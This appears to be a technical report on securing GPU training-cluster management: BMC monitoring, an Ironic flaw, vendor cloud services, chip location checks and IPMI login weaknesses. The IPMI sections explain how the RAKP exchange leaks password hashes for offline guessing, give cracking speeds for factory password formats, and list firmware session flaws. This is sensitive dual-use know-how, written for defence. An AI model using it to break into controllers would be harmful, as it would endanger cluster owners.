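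### Health: polling and events

Fleet software can monitor a server's health by polling, or asking the BMC for readings at regular intervals. At an illustrative rate of one request per server every 10 seconds, polling 10,000 servers takes 1,000 requests a second, which one well-built management server can handle. The true number is likely to be higher. On the eight-GPU systems in NVIDIA's power-capping guide, each GPU has its own Redfish address for power readings, so one round of those readings takes eight requests unless the BMC can combine them. A fleet of 10,000 GB200 compute trays would fill 556 racks. With the 89 management addresses per rack counted earlier, polling every address once every 10 seconds would take almost 5,000 requests a second.

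The BMCs are a tighter constraint. For GB200 and GB300 systems, NVIDIA recommends at most four client connections to each BMC. NVIDIA's power software uses two, leaving two for the fleet manager, the monitoring system and any engineer using a browser. NVIDIA also recommends that clients keep connections open and sign in once for a session token, so that the BMC's small processor doesn't have to check a password with every request.

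The BMC can instead report problems itself. A Redfish client registers an address, and the BMC sends a message there when an event occurs. In Cloudflare's configuration for GPU servers, for example, the BMC raises a critical alert when the GPU's temperature sensor goes above 92°C. A healthy server sends almost nothing, and a fault report can reach the software before the next poll.

Events have two weaknesses. A crashed BMC sends none, so it looks the same as a healthy one with nothing to report, and a shared fault can trigger a great many at once. If a cooling failure affected 50 racks of 18 compute trays each, 900 BMCs could send alerts within seconds of each other. A sensible design uses events for urgent faults and a slow poll to confirm that each BMC is still running. Polling 10,000 BMCs every five minutes takes only about 33 requests a second. Power control needs more frequent readings,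 but these can come from meters on the power equipment or from the hosts, as Meta's experience suggests.

Power readings also need to be accurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters in their racks' power supplies consistently read too high, and corrected them against sensors further up the power line. NVIDIA's pre-check for its power software compares the BMC's power readings with the host's for the same reason. A large difference usually means a fault, but could also mean that someone has tampered with one of the two. The pre-check also writes a power limit to each BMC and reads it back.

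### The management server and the Ironic flaw

The management server needs a login for every BMC. NVIDIA's power software also needs these logins, and its guide calls for a stored credential for every node before the pilot begins. A cluster that runs a fleet manager and separate power software may therefore have two complete sets of BMC logins in different places. Anyone who steals one set can sign in to every controller it covers, unless the network blocks them.

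An attacker may not need to steal BMC logins if they can get the management software to use them. CVE-2026-54423, a flaw in Ironic found by Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson, made this possible. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed it on 8 July 2026. Ironic has a function that passes raw IPMI commands to a server's BMC. One route to this function was correctly limited to system administrators, but Ironic also accepted the function as a step in deploying, cleaning or servicing a server. Anyone allowed to deploy a server directly through Ironic, or to start cleaning or servicing with steps of their own choice, could have Ironic sign in to that server's BMC and send it any commands they liked.

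These users could already choose the server's operating system and control the host. The flaw also gave them control of the BMC, which keeps its settings and accounts after a user hands the server back. A dishonest user might therefore have left changes on the BMC that affected the next user. According to the advisory, the flaw was limited to the BMC of the server concerned, so it did not by itself give access to the whole fleet, but a user with permission to deploy many servers could have exploited it on each.

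INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54423* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54423* (2026), the official record, lists high privileges as a requirement for the attacker and rates the effect as high for availability but low for confidentiality and integrity. The low ratings seem too low for a training cluster, because control of a BMC often leads to control of its host. However, ordinary cloud customers usually request machines through another OpenStack service and have no direct access to Ironic, so there are fewer possible attackers.

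The patches add a blocklist that forbids raw IPMI commands in certain provisioning methods. The flaw affects Ironic from version 22.1.0, and the fixed releases are 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1. OpenStack warns that sites with a legitimate use for the function should check that the patch doesn't break their procedures.

It was one of several faults in Ironic's access control disclosed in 2026. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-023* (June 2026) describes an interface that could return stored secrets, such as network storage logins, to users who should have seen them masked. Debian's package notes list another fault, which let a project manager reassign storage records containing secrets to a different server. In a separate notice, *OSSN-0106*, Kreger and Faulkner advise operators to make the addresses that ramdisks use to contact Ironic reachable only from the networks where those ramdisks run.

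Isolating the cluster from the internet would not have stopped someone inside it from using the July flaw, because the user, Ironic and the BMC would all have been inside the isolated network. The patch would not have reached the cluster until somebody brought it in.

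## Which manufacturer services expect a connection to the outside

Makers of servers and GPUs offer services that report faults, monitor hardware, supply firmware, issue licences and check that devices are genuine. Most are designed for clusters with internet access, so an owner who plans to isolate a cluster needs to know which ones its machines depend on. Almost all are optional or have an offline version, though checks on the location of exported chips may become an exception.

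A reporting service sends data out, so someone who obtains it can learn which machines and firmware versions the owner has and how hard the GPUs are working. A remote-control service also accepts commands, so someone who takes over the owner's account with the manufacturer, or the manufacturer's own systems, can switch machines off or change their firmware.

Firewall rules alone don't show whether a manufacturer's service only collects data or can also send commands. In nearly all these services, the site opens the connection, because firewalls usually allow outgoing connections and block incoming ones. But an open connection carries data both ways, and the manufacturer's replies can contain commands. An owner who sees only outgoing connections in the firewall's log may therefore still have BMCs that accept commands from outside.

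### Support services and cloud consoles

The large server makers all have a service that reports failed parts to the manufacturer automatically. Dell's secure connect gateway is a program that the customer runs on site. It collects alerts, inventory and logs from the servers and sends them to Dell, which can open a support case and dispatch a part. HPE's Insight Remote Support also works through a server on the customer's site, while Lenovo's Call Home can send fault data directly from the BMC. Supermicro's Server Manager can optionally email fault reports to the company's support staff.

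An isolated cluster can do without all of these services. Staff can download the log from the BMC, check it for sensitive information, and send it to the manufacturer from another computer. If each of 10,000 servers needed one repair a year, staff would send about 27 reports a day. At ten minutes each, the reports would take four and a half hours a day, which is inconvenient but hardly justifies keeping a connection open.

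For some products, Dell's gateway also lets Dell's engineers start a remote session on the customer's equipment. A companion program lets the customer forbid these sessions or approve them one at a time. An owner who installed the gateway only for its fault reports should check this setting.

Cloud consoles such as HPE's Compute Ops Management and Cisco's Intersight are websites mainly intended for remote control, where an administrator can manage servers at many sites. The BMC, or a gateway near it, connects to the manufacturer's cloud and waits for instructions, such as to switch the power, change settings or install firmware. The console doesn't need the BMC's password because the BMC has already enrolled with the cloud service. Changing every BMC password would therefore not lock out someone who had stolen the console account.

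The owner can make Intersight's connection read-only, so that the console shows a server's inventory and health but cannot change anything. This reduces the risk a good deal, though it relies on the software at the owner's end to refuse commands. Cisco also sells a version of Intersight that runs entirely on the customer's premises, and HPE has an on-site management product, OneView. Either would put the console inside the boundary.

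### NVIDIA's GPU monitoring service

NVIDIA's free service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a software agent on each host and doesn't use the BMC. The agent reads the GPUs' power, temperature, utilisation and memory errors through NVIDIA's driver. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent also reads the state of the host's processors, memory, disks and network. It sends the results to a cloud service that displays the whole fleet, raises alerts and recommends repairs.

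To enrol a host, staff create a token on NVIDIA's website and give it to the agent, which exchanges it for its own credential. The agent then sends data to NVIDIA over an encrypted web connection. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a new machine appears on the dashboard within one to five minutes, and the service keeps its data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. NVIDIA also plans to gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures.

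This data is worth protecting even though it contains no model weights. A year of utilisation graphs for every GPU at an AI company would show roughly when each large training run started, how long it lasted and how many GPUs it used.

Fleet Intelligence is a reporting service. NVIDIA describes its agent as read-only and unable to change the host's configuration, and publishes the source code so that customers can check what it collects. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reports NVIDIA's assurance that the platform has no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor. The published code is good evidence of what the agent is designed to do, but weaker evidence that it has no exploitable bug. Customers who install each new version without examining it are trusting NVIDIA's release process. The agent also runs on the same hosts that hold the model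 weights, so a flaw in it could matter more than a flaw in a monitoring program running elsewhere.

The owner can end the connection with one command, which deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to. NVIDIA's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, also documents an offline mode "for environments without network access". In this mode the agent collects data for a set period and writes it to CSV or JSON files that other monitoring software can read, but the owner doesn't get the cloud service's analysis.

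### Firmware catalogues, licences and attestation

A firmware catalogue is a list of current versions that a BMC or management server can compare with the installed firmware. Dell, for example, publishes one online, and its BMCs can download updates from it directly. The request reveals little, but the downloaded update can replace the most privileged software on the machine. A signature check should stop an altered file, so the main remaining risks are faulty or outdated releases and flaws in the check. Manufacturers also let customers download complete sets of updates, so a cluster can install from a local copy.

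Licensing usually does not require a cluster to have an internet connection. A BMC's paid features usually need only a key that staff install once. NVIDIA's Base Command Manager needs a licence for the cluster, but staff can request it from a different computer if the head node is offline. Each client of NVIDIA's virtual GPU software borrows a licence for a limited time and has to keep renewing it, either from NVIDIA's cloud or from a licence server that the customer runs on site. A training cluster that gives each job whole GPUs, without dividing them between virtual machines, may not need this software.

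There is a stronger case for giving attestation an outside connection, since its purpose is to have someone trustworthy check a device. In Fleet Intelligence's online form of attestation, the agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA. The agent sends this evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with a reference file that NVIDIA produced when it built the GPU's firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or on demand. They work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the monitoring also supports the older Hopper chips.

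At enrolment the agent also stores an address where it can get a nonce, a random number used only once. A signed report that includes a fresh nonce cannot be a copy of one made before someone tampered with the GPU. A server inside the boundary can also supply the nonce, and it can compare the report with the reference files if staff bring them in. NVIDIA's attestation software includes a local verifier for this purpose. An isolated owner mainly loses speed, because if NVIDIA withdraws trust from a certificate, the local verifier will accept it until staff bring in that information.

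| Service | Data sent | Who starts the connection | Can commands come back? | Can the owner switch it off? | Offline form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell secure connect gateway | Alerts, inventory, logs | Gateway on site | For some products, through remote support sessions | Yes | Staff export logs and send them |
| HPE Insight Remote Support | Alerts, inventory, logs | Server on site | Not as part of fault reporting | Yes | Staff export logs and send them |
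| Lenovo Call Home | Fault data, contact details | BMC or management server | Not as part of fault reporting | Yes | Staff export logs and send them |
| Supermicro service calls | Fault reports by email | Management server | No | Yes | Ordinary support request |
| Cloud consoles (HPE, Cisco) | Inventory, health, settings | BMC or gateway on site | Yes: power, settings, firmware | Yes, and Cisco's has a read-only setting | Management software on site |
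| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | GPU and host readings, versions, errors | Agent on the host | No, by design | Yes, unless NVIDIA requires it | Agent writes to files |
| Firmware catalogues | Request for a list or file | BMC or management server | No, but new firmware can | Yes | Local copy |
| NVIDIA virtual GPU licences | Licence requests | Licensed client | No, but a licence can lapse | Not while using the software | Licence server on site |
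| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | Signed measurements of the GPU | Agent on the host | Only a pass or fail | Yes | Local verifier and reference files |

These details vary by model and software version, so an owner should confirm them for the installed equipment. Blocking the connections for a week before the cluster goes into service would be a simple test of whether anything depends on them.

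### How a location check works

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. A location check is meant to show that a chip is still in the country its buyer declared. To be convincing, the check needs evidence that the chip's holder can't fake. Fleet Intelligence's dashboard has a "compute zone" field for location, but customers fill it in themselves, so a smuggler could enter anything.

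The leading proposal uses the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. The time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

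d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v is the speed of light in optical fibre (about 200,000 kilometres per second), t is the time between sending the signal and receiving the answer, and p is the least time the chip needs to prepare the answer. Each millisecond of round-trip travel time therefore allows at most 100 kilometres between them. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 25 milliseconds. An answer that took 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 500 kilometres of the server.

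Someone cheating can delay the chip's answer but can't make it travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. The proof fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and puts a copy near the server. It also becomes less precise if signing time varies, since each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

NVIDIA has built similar software. An NVIDIA official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* said it would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs. The company later confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

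### What the law and NVIDIA would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had not endorsed it.

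In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Legis1, the House bill gives the department 180 days from enactment to set the first requirements. If the final text keeps that deadline and the bill becomes law at the end of December, the requirements would be due around the end of June 2027.

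The Act would not necessarily require regular contact from the data centre. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, checks through a landmark server, or any other method the Commerce Secretary approves. It would also accept periodic certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips, provided that the company shows it has kept secure control of them. Infobae's description from November 2026 still includes inspections and sworn statements alongside electronic checks. Whether an isolated site would need an outside connection would therefore depend on the detailed rules, which the Commerce Department would write later.

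NVIDIA's own requirement may arrive sooner. NVIDIA described its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, as opt-in when it announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the large cluster counted earlier.

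Fleet Intelligence normally needs regular contact with NVIDIA's cloud, because its agent keeps sending data there. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't specify how often a provider must verify its chips or whether files from the offline mode would count. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are.

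Neither measure covers an AI company that trains models in its own US data centre. The company would be affected if it rented servers from a foreign neocloud, because NVIDIA's agent would presumably have to run on the hosts that hold the company's weights. The Act could also apply to a cluster that the company built abroad with exported chips. In that case, a US company might be able to use certification, if the final rules keep that option, while a foreign company would have to rely on audits or electronic checks.

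### The case for location checks and the objections

Smuggling is large enough to justify some kind of check. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. Grunewald describes shell companies that import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on, in shipments of anywhere from a handful to 10,000. BIS has few inspectors for the number of sites. Electronic checks could cover every chip, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found they were also the cheapest option.

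The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, argues that checks would also help exporters, because without them BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. It also argues that checks based on response times protect privacy. That seems right for the method alone, which needs only a chip's identity and a time measurement, but it is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which sends NVIDIA a detailed record of how the customer uses its machines.

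The chip industry mainly objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements but "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible. The checks may still be unreliable for older chips. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 that vendors in Shenzhen openly sold.

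The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a second objection, warning that compulsory location features could make the chips and the systems that use them less secure. This objection applies more to firmware checks, which add code that must answer messages from outside and can have flaws, than to audits, which add no code to the chip.

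China's cybersecurity regulator has raised a more political version of the same worry, questioning NVIDIA about whether the US could use location features as backdoors into secure systems. NVIDIA denied this. It had already rejected remote shutdown in August 2025, when some American commentators and policymakers proposed it. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's position that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in.

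A read-only agent that the customer installs can't shut down a GPU, so the published design supports NVIDIA on that narrow point. According to Infobae, the Act wouldn't allow the US to disable a diverted chip either. But a foreign owner must also consider what later versions might do, and a manufacturer's assurance can't bind a future government. Foster has already announced a stricter bill for 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to verify its licence before going online.

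### Location checks at an isolated site

Checking a chip's location by response time can't work at a site with no connection, or through a one-way gateway, because a signal has to go in and the answer has to come out within milliseconds. Staff could carry a nonce in on a drive and bring the signed answers out. That would prove the owner still had access to the chips, but not where they were, because with a day's delay the answers could have come from anywhere on earth.

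Audits are the obvious offline method, and the draft Act already allowed for them. Inspecting a large cluster need not take long. If a smuggler had removed 5% of the racks, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At ten minutes per rack, this would take ten hours. The drawback for the owner is having to let outsiders into a building that it closed to protect the weights. Inspectors could work under escort and read the chips' identities on the owner's equipment, so that they would not have to connect any of their own.

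With a filtered two-way connection, the owner could allow location checks and very little else. A small relay at the boundary would pass a fixed-length nonce in and a fixed-length signed answer out. If each of 100,000 GPUs answered once a day with 10 kilobytes, one gigabyte would leave the site daily. An attacker who replaced every answer with stolen data would need about 2,000 days to send out a two-terabyte model. Theft would be harder if the relay verified each signature before passing on the answer. Such a relay protects the weights much better than giving every host its own connection to NVIDIA's cloud, but it is incompatible with the stricter degrees of isolation.

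Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor the methods listed in the July 2025 draft exempt a site just because it is isolated. Under the Act, a site might not need an exemption if the Commerce Department accepts audits. Foster's licensing plan would be harder to reconcile with isolation. If a processor had to contact a licensing server before running, the cluster would need an outside connection to start work, unless the law let staff carry in signed licences by hand.

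## Weaknesses in the IPMI login and how many controllers have them

A cluster with no outside connections still has thousands of BMCs on its management network, and many of them accept logins through IPMI. In IPMI 2.0, a BMC sends a value computed from an account's password to anyone who starts to log in, before verifying their identity. Someone who has broken into one machine on the management network can therefore collect these values from other BMCs and work out the weaker passwords.

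### The RAKP exchange

RAKP is the login exchange of IPMI 2.0. First the client (the software that wants to log in) and the BMC agree on algorithms and session numbers. Then they exchange four messages:

1. The client sends a random number, a username and the privilege level it wants.
2. The BMC sends a random number of its own and a keyed hash made with that account's password.
3. The client sends a different keyed hash made with the same password, which proves that it knows the password.
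4. The BMC confirms, and the session opens.

A hash is a short code computed from some data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. A keyed hash, or HMAC, also depends on a secret key, so only someone who has the key can compute it. The hash in the second message is:

h = HMAC(K, M)

Here K is the account's password, and M joins the two session numbers, the two random numbers, the server's identifier, the requested privilege level and the username. Moore points out that every part of M is public. The client therefore knows h and M but does not know K.

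The BMC sends its hash before the client has proved its own identity. This lets the client check that it has reached the real BMC, because an impostor wouldn't know the password. An attacker keeps the second message, which contains the hash, and never sends the third.

The attacker needs only one request per account and can then guess passwords without contacting the BMC again. They compute the HMAC for one candidate password after another on their own hardware until the result matches h. These guesses cause no failed logins on the BMC, so it can't lock the account or raise an alarm about repeated attempts.

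The attacker needs a valid username, but this is often easy to guess because many BMCs have an account called ADMIN or root. NVIDIA's offensive security team also found BMC firmware whose response times showed which usernames were valid.

RAKP also forces the BMC to store passwords in a recoverable form. A well-designed login system stores only a one-way hash of each password, so a thief who copies the hashes still has to guess the passwords. A BMC can't do this, because it needs the actual password as the key K. In 2013, Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* described Supermicro BMCs that kept their passwords in clear text.

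The makers that Moore examined now encrypt the passwords, but the BMC must also hold the key to decrypt them. OpenBMC keeps the key material in a file beside the passwords, so anyone who can read a BMC's storage can recover every password on it. Supermicro built one key into its firmware, and that key decrypts the passwords on any BMC running the same family of firmware. Lenovo's approach is better because it stores a separate key for each board in a protected chip. If a whole fleet shares one password, a thief needs to read the storage of only one BMC, which could come from a server the owner threw away.

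### Which faults are settings

The early hash is part of the IPMI 2.0 specification, so any product that follows the specification has this flaw. Dan Farmer, a security researcher, published it in 2013, and it is listed as CVE-2013-4786 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Vulners' *CVE-2013-4786* rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support notice for one of its storage products, states that there is no patch and recommends disabling network access to IPMI.

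Farmer also drew attention to two faults that owners can remove by changing a setting. One is cipher suite zero. A cipher suite is a numbered combination of algorithms that the client and the BMC can agree to use, and the specification defines number zero as having no authentication. If a BMC accepts it, anyone with a valid username can log in with any password. According to Rapid7, BMCs from HP, Dell and Supermicro accepted it in 2013.

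The other is the anonymous account, which has an empty username. Many BMCs shipped with this account enabled and its password empty.

Moore's scan of the public internet in 2026 found 40,634 hosts that responded to IPMI, with these faults:

| Fault | Where it comes from | Remedy | Public hosts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC sends a password hash before login | Specification | Restrict who can reach IPMI, or switch it off; use long random passwords | 24,129 (59.4%) |
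| BMC accepts an empty username | Setting | Disable the account | 7,614 (18.7%) |
| BMC accepts cipher suite zero | Setting | Disable the suite | 697 (1.7%) |

The first figure is below 100% at least partly because some firmware rejects usernames that don't exist, and a scanner has to guess them. A host that sent the scanner no hash may well send one to somebody who knows a valid username.

Few public hosts now accept a login with cipher suite zero. About 20,000 listed it among the suites they offered, but only 697 completed a login with it. An audit that checks only the list can therefore overstate a fleet's exposure, and testing the login itself is more reliable.

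### Lava's survey of public controllers

On 6 May 2026, researchers at Lava, an Israeli security company, searched for IPMI services on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that they found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet and that 24,650 of them, or two-thirds, returned a password hash before login. More than 14,000 of the controllers were in the United States, according to The Hacker News.

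Lava then tried to recover passwords from the hashes. On 6,240 controllers, the hash for an empty username matched a weak password. On another 2,340, the hash for a named account such as ADMIN or root matched a password from a public wordlist. Lava recovered many of the named-account passwords within minutes.

BTW Media warns against reading too much into these counts. One internet address can lead to several machines or change hands, so the number of addresses may differ from the number of servers. A hash only lets someone test password guesses, and a match doesn't show that anyone has logged in. Supermicro made more than half of the responding BMCs, but comparing its products with others would also require knowing how many of each maker's servers are in use.

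The case most relevant to AI concerns a US company that rents out whole GPU servers. Its published policy allowed researchers to test its internet-facing systems. Lava collected hashes from two neighbouring addresses, both with current Supermicro boards, and recovered both passwords. Each matched the format of the factory passwords that Supermicro prints on a chassis sticker, so the company had apparently put the servers into service without changing them. The researchers didn't log in. They reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure.

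Public exposure has probably fallen since Farmer's work. Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online* reported that Moore had found more than 100,000 vulnerable servers and workstations online. Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted over 35,000 from Supermicro alone, nearly as many as Lava found from all makers. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, and it leaves out private networks, where BMCs are supposed to be and outsiders can't count them.

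### How long a password lasts

Supermicro used to ship its BMCs with the username ADMIN and the password ADMIN. A Californian law required something better, and since November 2019 new systems have come with a password of their own, made of exactly ten random capital letters. The number of possible passwords is:

26¹⁰ = 141,167,095,653,376, or about 141 trillion

Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try all 141 trillion possible passwords in an hour, which works out to about 39 billion guesses a second. On average, they would find the right password after 30 minutes.

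The estimate looks cautious. Lava's own server, with eight RTX 6000 PRO cards, tried every possible eight-character HPE factory password in 32 seconds. If the format allows all 26 capital letters and all ten digits, there are 36⁸ or 2.8 trillion candidates, so the server made 88 billion guesses a second. At that speed, trying every password in the Supermicro format would take 27 minutes.

Longer passwords are much harder to crack. This table uses the slower rate of 39 billion guesses a second for eight GPUs. The last column assumes an attacker with a cluster of 100,000 similar GPUs, who can guess 12,500 times as fast.

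| Random password | Candidates | Eight GPUs try them all in | 100,000 GPUs try them all in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 capital letters | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 hour | 0.3 seconds |
| 16 capital letters | 4.4 × 10²² | 35,000 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 capital letters, small letters and digits | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 38.5 billion years | 3.1 million years |

A random 16-character password from the full set of letters and digits is therefore safe from guessing, even by an attacker with a very large cluster. It fits within the 20 bytes that IPMI 2.0 allows, and fleet software can set it automatically. The table doesn't apply to passwords that people make up, which are much easier to guess than random ones of the same length.

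Giving each BMC a different password also multiplies the attacker's work. Each hash includes fresh random numbers, so an attacker can't compute one table of hashes and use it on every machine. Cracking the factory passwords on 10,000 Supermicro servers would take eight GPUs up to 10,000 hours. But 800 GPUs could do it in at most 100 hours, and an attacker may need only one password to get started.

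Some owners never change the factory password. Moore found 694 HPE controllers that still had theirs, at 84 organisations, and only six were on the public internet. The real number is probably higher, because his team had finished searching only the passwords made entirely of digits. Blade servers, which owners set up through a shared enclosure instead of one controller at a time, contained 490 of the 694. And 269 of the 694 were running the last firmware that HPE released for that generation, so their owners had kept the firmware up to date without changing the password.

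Supermicro told Lava that the attack was plausible with current GPUs and repeated its advice to change the default password during setup. It also said it would consider longer passwords or a wider choice of characters for future hardware.

### The runZero study

A long random password does not protect a BMC with a flaw that lets an attacker skip the password check. In 2026, Moore looked for such flaws with colleagues at runZero, a company he co-founded. runZero sells software that finds exposed devices on a customer's network, so it gains from alarming results. It also published OOBscan, the scanner that produced the study's population figures, as open source, so others can repeat the public scan, though not the measurements from private networks.

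The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, unpacked them and translated the machine code back into readable code. They ran what they could in emulation and confirmed some of the results on nine physical servers. As they found problems, they measured how many deployed devices had them.

Language models did a large part of the work. From 1 July to 2 August, they processed 38 billion tokens (the word fragments they read and write). Most of this was the same material read again, and the models wrote 161 million tokens. Half of the total went on measuring large numbers of devices and only 6% on developing exploits.

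Moore had eight AI models examine the same piece of HPE firmware, then checked their answers line by line. All eight found six of the twelve problems he tracked, but two problems appeared in only one model's results. Some models overstated a problem or described a safety check that the code didn't contain. Using several models catches more flaws, but someone still has to verify each finding.

Most of the leads failed that test, and the team ended with 123 confirmed findings from 620 leads. Moore lists five suspected flaws that turned out to be false. Three had reached a draft advisory, and two had gone to a maker with caveats. A draft advisory is therefore weaker evidence than a demonstration on real hardware or confirmation from the maker.

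Moore rates nine of the 123 findings as critical and 14 as high. The findings cover 31 makers, some of which, such as Lantronix and Eaton, make serial consoles or power equipment. The team drafted 35 advisories for eight makers. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the findings, but four chains of flaws in three makers' firmware let an attacker without one gain Administrator access.

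### Flaws in how BMCs handle sessions

The RAKP hash is a weakness in the protocol, while the new flaws are mistakes in the firmware that carries it out. Makers can fix them with an update. The study also covers flaws in Redfish and ways to make lasting changes to firmware, but the flaws in IPMI sessions fall mainly into these classes:

| Class | What the BMC does wrong | Effect | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
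| Confused login state | Accepts login steps out of order, mixes up authentication modes, or reads the same flags differently at different steps | Login without the password, or with more privilege than the account has | CVE-2026-65206, 65219, 65220 |
| Session reassignment | Lets a client change the identity attached to an open session | An ordinary user can become an administrator | CVE-2026-16140, 16141 |
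| Protection not enforced | Accepts plain commands in a session that should be encrypted and authenticated | A stranger can insert commands into an operator's session | CVE-2026-65205, 65216 |
| Predictable session numbers | Issues numbers in sequence instead of at random | A stranger can guess which session to target | CVE-2026-65217 |
| Built-in keys | Accepts a key that is the same in every copy of the firmware | Login without the password | |

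According to Kerner, Supermicro added one of the built-in keys, a fixed password, to stop BMCs from leaking real password hashes, but the password became a way to bypass the login.

BMCs that fail to enforce encryption are a particular problem for large fleets, because monitoring software tends to keep sessions open for a long time. The client and the BMC agree to encrypt and authenticate every message, but the BMC then checks only the messages marked as protected. An attacker can therefore insert an unprotected command into an open session, and it runs with that session's privilege. Moore found the same mistake in the code of three makers. An owner can limit the damage by giving the monitoring software a read-only account, though this may not be enough on firmware that also allows session reassignment.

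One maker's firmware uses predictable session numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to see the traffic. The scans found predictable or fixed session numbers on 20,071 public hosts and 29,149 devices on private networks.

Researchers had hardly examined this part of BMC firmware before Moore did. He counts only one published flaw at this level between 2013 and his own work, so it isn't surprising that a determined search found several.

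### How many controllers an attacker could enter

Moore presented the study in two talks in August 2026, and their totals differ. The figures here come from the slides of the first, at the Black Hat conference. The public scan received answers from 126,151 hosts. Of these, 83,659 were BMCs and 27,796 were decoys, which are machines that researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers. The comparison of exposure before and after the new findings uses a slightly smaller public population, along with a sample of devices from the internal networks of runZero's customers:

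| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Return a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Need no credential, counting only flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Need no credential, with the new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The last row counts devices that an attacker could enter, though most of them may never have had an intruder. It leaves out devices whose passwords an attacker could recover by guessing.

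Private networks look somewhat worse than the internet in the last row mostly because the public total includes decoys, which hardly any customer would have on an internal network. If the smaller public population contains the same 27,796 decoys, it has 97,634 real devices, and 28,785 of those is 29.5%, almost exactly the internal figure. The gap in password hashes is real, since even without the decoys about 24% of the public devices return a hash, compared with 47% of the internal ones.

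The second talk, at DEF CON, reported a rise from 8% to 21% on the public internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. Moore's slides for that talk count default and weak passwords, which may explain the higher starting figures but not the lower final figure for the internet. Kerner's article uses the DEF CON figures. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives another set of totals, 86,000 BMCs on the internet and 120,000 internal devices.

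Even the Black Hat slides give two counts of public hosts that answer IPMI, the 40,634 used earlier and the 50,945 in this table. The number returning a hash varies much less, at 24,129 and 23,288, and Lava's figure of 24,650 is close to both. About 24,000 seems a sound estimate, although Lava and runZero both relied on Shodan, so their results aren't fully independent.

Kerner concludes that exposure has got worse since 2013. That is fair in the sense that an attacker could enter the remaining controllers more easily, but the number on the public internet has probably not grown.

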